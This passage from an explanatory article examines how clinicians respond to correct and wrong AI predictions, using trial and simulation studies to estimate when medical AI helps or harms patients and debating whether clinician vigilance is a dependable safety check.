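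| Decision | Gain from right predictions (*G*) | Loss from wrong predictions (*L*) | Break-even error share | Net change at 21% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6 points | 10 points | 37.5% | +2.7 points |
| Treatment | 5 points | 12 points | 29% | +1.5 points |

The net gain in diagnostic accuracy is close to the 2.9 percentage points from the standard model in Jabbour and colleagues' JAMA trial. That trial's break-even share of about 20 percent counts only deliberately biased predictions, not the standard model's ordinary mistakes, so it measures something different.

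These break-even shares are approximate. The published accuracies are whole percentages, so rounding alone could put the figure for diagnosis between 31 and 44 percent. Both sets of predictions were also mixed, with the model right on 91 percent of the "right" set and 10 percent of the "wrong" set. If right predictions had the same effect in both sets, and wrong ones did too, the gain from a right prediction would be about 8 points and the loss from a wrong one about 12. The break-even share would then be 39 percent, and the model's true share of errors about 26 percent.

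The formula also assumes that *G* and *L* do not change with the share of errors. Clinicians who notice many mistakes may start to ignore the software, which would reduce both the benefit and the harm. If both fell in the same proportion, the break-even share would not change. If clinicians instead learned to recognise the mistakes, only the harm would fall, and the software could make more errors before it did more harm than good on average.

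### An average gain with a loss for one group

The calculation can also be done separately for each group of patients, and a group benefits only if its own share of errors is below the break-even point. The JAMA trial's age-biased model, for example, was probably wrong about pneumonia for roughly seven in ten patients aged 80 or older. With the follow-up study's gain and loss for diagnosis, accuracy for these patients would change by

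0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 10 = −5.2 points

If the model were wrong for only one in ten younger patients, physicians' accuracy in diagnosing them would rise by 4.4 points. In a hospital where one patient in five is 80 or older, average accuracy would rise by about 2.5 points. An evaluation that reported only this average would make the software look effective, although it made diagnoses worse for the oldest patients.

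In their editorial, Khera and colleagues similarly expect patients to benefit where the model performs well and to be harmed where it is inaccurate. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers on the JAMA trial, told Malcom and Smith that relying on a biased model could also amplify existing bias. If low scores lead clinicians to miss heart failure more often in women, their records will contain still fewer diagnoses for women, and a model trained on those records could learn a stronger bias.

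### Missed pneumonia and needless antibiotics

Accuracy counts a missed pneumonia and an unnecessary course of antibiotics as one error each. Two physicians might each see 100 patients, half of them with pneumonia. If the first misses ten cases and gives five patients needless antibiotics, while the second misses five cases and treats ten patients needlessly, both are 85 percent accurate. But if a missed pneumonia does five times as much harm as a needless course of antibiotics, the first physician's errors do 55 units of harm and the second's do 35.

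Jabbour and colleagues note that in acute respiratory failure, missed treatment may be more harmful than unnecessary treatment, and cite a review of delayed antibiotics in severe bacterial infections. Their own results suggest that the model's gain in accuracy came from preventing unnecessary treatment:

| Share of treatment errors | Right predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Absent conditions treated | fell from 23% to 17% | rose from 40% to 55% |
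| Present conditions left untreated | fell from 15% to 13% | rose from 31% to 41% |

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a fifth of the 135 conditions were present, as in the research group's earlier patient set. That makes 27 present and 108 absent, and about 14 of each had a wrong prediction. If clinicians saw the model's prediction for every condition once, the changes would be

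missed treatments: 14 × 0.10 − 13 × 0.02 ≈ 1.1 more

unnecessary treatments: 94 × 0.06 − 14 × 0.15 ≈ 3.5 fewer

Accuracy rises because the total number of errors falls. But if a missed treatment does more than about three times as much harm as an unnecessary one, the software does more harm than good. That threshold would stay near three even if 40 percent of the conditions were present.

The estimate for missed treatments is uncertain because the two-point improvement with correct predictions could be due to chance. If correct predictions reduced missed treatments by ten points rather than two, the estimated increase would almost disappear. A hospital would still need to know both error rates, since a 1.5-point gain in treatment accuracy could come with more or fewer untreated patients.

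### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Intensive care physicians rejected wrong advice much more often in a simulation that included some features of a real ward missing from the surveys. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) placed 38 physicians in a mock ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure.

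The physicians then saw six dose recommendations, four safe and two unsafe. They believed the recommendations came from an AI system, but the researchers had written them. The physicians could revise their own doses, and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses automatically.

Physicians stopped 83 percent of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the 152 safe ones. Counting requests for a senior opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92 percent and leaves about six that passed without either response. According to the study's summary, 92 percent "rejected" unsafe advice, but that figure includes physicians who only asked for a senior opinion.

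By comparison, the internists and emergency physicians in the 2021 radiograph experiment rejected only 38 percent of wrong suggestions. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made physicians stop them more often. In a pilot test, doctors agreed with the researchers' safe and unsafe labels 93 percent of the time, according to the companion paper *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*. The physicians had also chosen their own doses before seeing the AI's, and knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively. A slightly excessive dose from a trusted tool might be much harder to catch.

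Usable eye-tracking data from 19 of the physicians suggest how they recognised the danger. When a recommendation was unsafe, they looked more often at the AI screen, but no more often at the AI's explanations, the chart, the monitor or the mannequin. They may simply have compared the recommended dose with the one they expected, which works well for an extreme dose. It would work less well for a plausible but wrong diagnosis of pneumonia, because the evidence against it is in the patient's results.

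### Colleagues as a second check

The simulation also gives some idea of how colleagues might help. Physicians asked for a second opinion in 40 percent of cases before seeing the AI's advice and in 57 percent after seeing an unsafe recommendation. Junior physicians asked more often than senior ones (70 compared with 28 percent), so both groups stopped or referred almost the same share of unsafe recommendations.

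Asking for help had no drawbacks in the simulation, and the physicians were under no time pressure. On a real ward, a junior physician on a night shift may hesitate to wake a consultant. The consultant's opinion may also be less independent than it seems if they have seen the same AI score.

Colleagues can also persuade physicians to accept unsafe advice. In one of each physician's unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, went from stopping an unsafe recommendation to accepting it. The study included only 38 of these attempts, too few to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere.

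### Live consultations and evidence from the bedside

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested an assistant that suggested diagnoses while listening to a consultation. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. They included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it.

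When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time. Physicians who could not see it did so 38.8 percent of the time, so not every shared mistake can be attributed to the AI. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance. The cases came from primary care and were deliberately difficult. One of the study's three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

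Evidence from real patients with acute respiratory failure is scarcer. Gupta, Pearce and colleagues (2025) reviewed AI tools that researchers had compared with a control group outside simulations. Their paper, *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, describes the tools' real-world clinical impact as unclear. Researchers can't ethically give deliberately wrong advice about a real patient, and even software they believe is good can do harm. Festor and colleagues cite an alert system for acute kidney injury that performed well on past records but worsened patients' outcomes in use.

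### Who should catch the errors?

According to AuntMinnie, Khera and colleagues called the JAMA trial's results concerning because clinicians may defer to a model over their own judgment. Later commentators have questioned whether hospitals should rely on clinicians to catch a model's mistakes. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) argues that clinicians' vigilance is unreliable and suggests designing AI systems to support it. Toro-Tobon goes further, arguing that keeping a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) reports a similar argument by Christopher Myers, a professor at the university's business school, who calls the burden on physicians "almost superhuman".

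The follow-up study only partly supports these criticisms. Its clinicians did not reliably guard against wrong scores, but they prevented about four-fifths of the loss that accepting them all would have caused.

Proposed alternatives range from closer monitoring of AI tools to a smaller role for clinicians. The JAMA Summit, a meeting of experts on AI in medicine, called for systems to track AI tools after hospitals adopt them, similar to those for drugs, according to Stanford Medicine (2025). The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises proposals by the scholar Price, who warns that rushed care, most common in poorly funded settings, leaves little room for careful oversight. This is a reason for caution in applying to those settings the results of a survey in which most participants worked at university hospitals. In the short term, Price proposes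 giving clinicians a clear and limited role in checking AI, with training and support. In the long term, he wants regulators to evaluate some systems as independent tools that work without constant supervision.

The follow-up study's model would be a poor replacement for clinicians. It was right on about 74 percent of its 135 predictions, while clinicians were right on about 76 percent without it and 79 percent when they saw all its scores. Using the model alone would have eliminated automation bias but lowered accuracy from about 79 to 74 percent.
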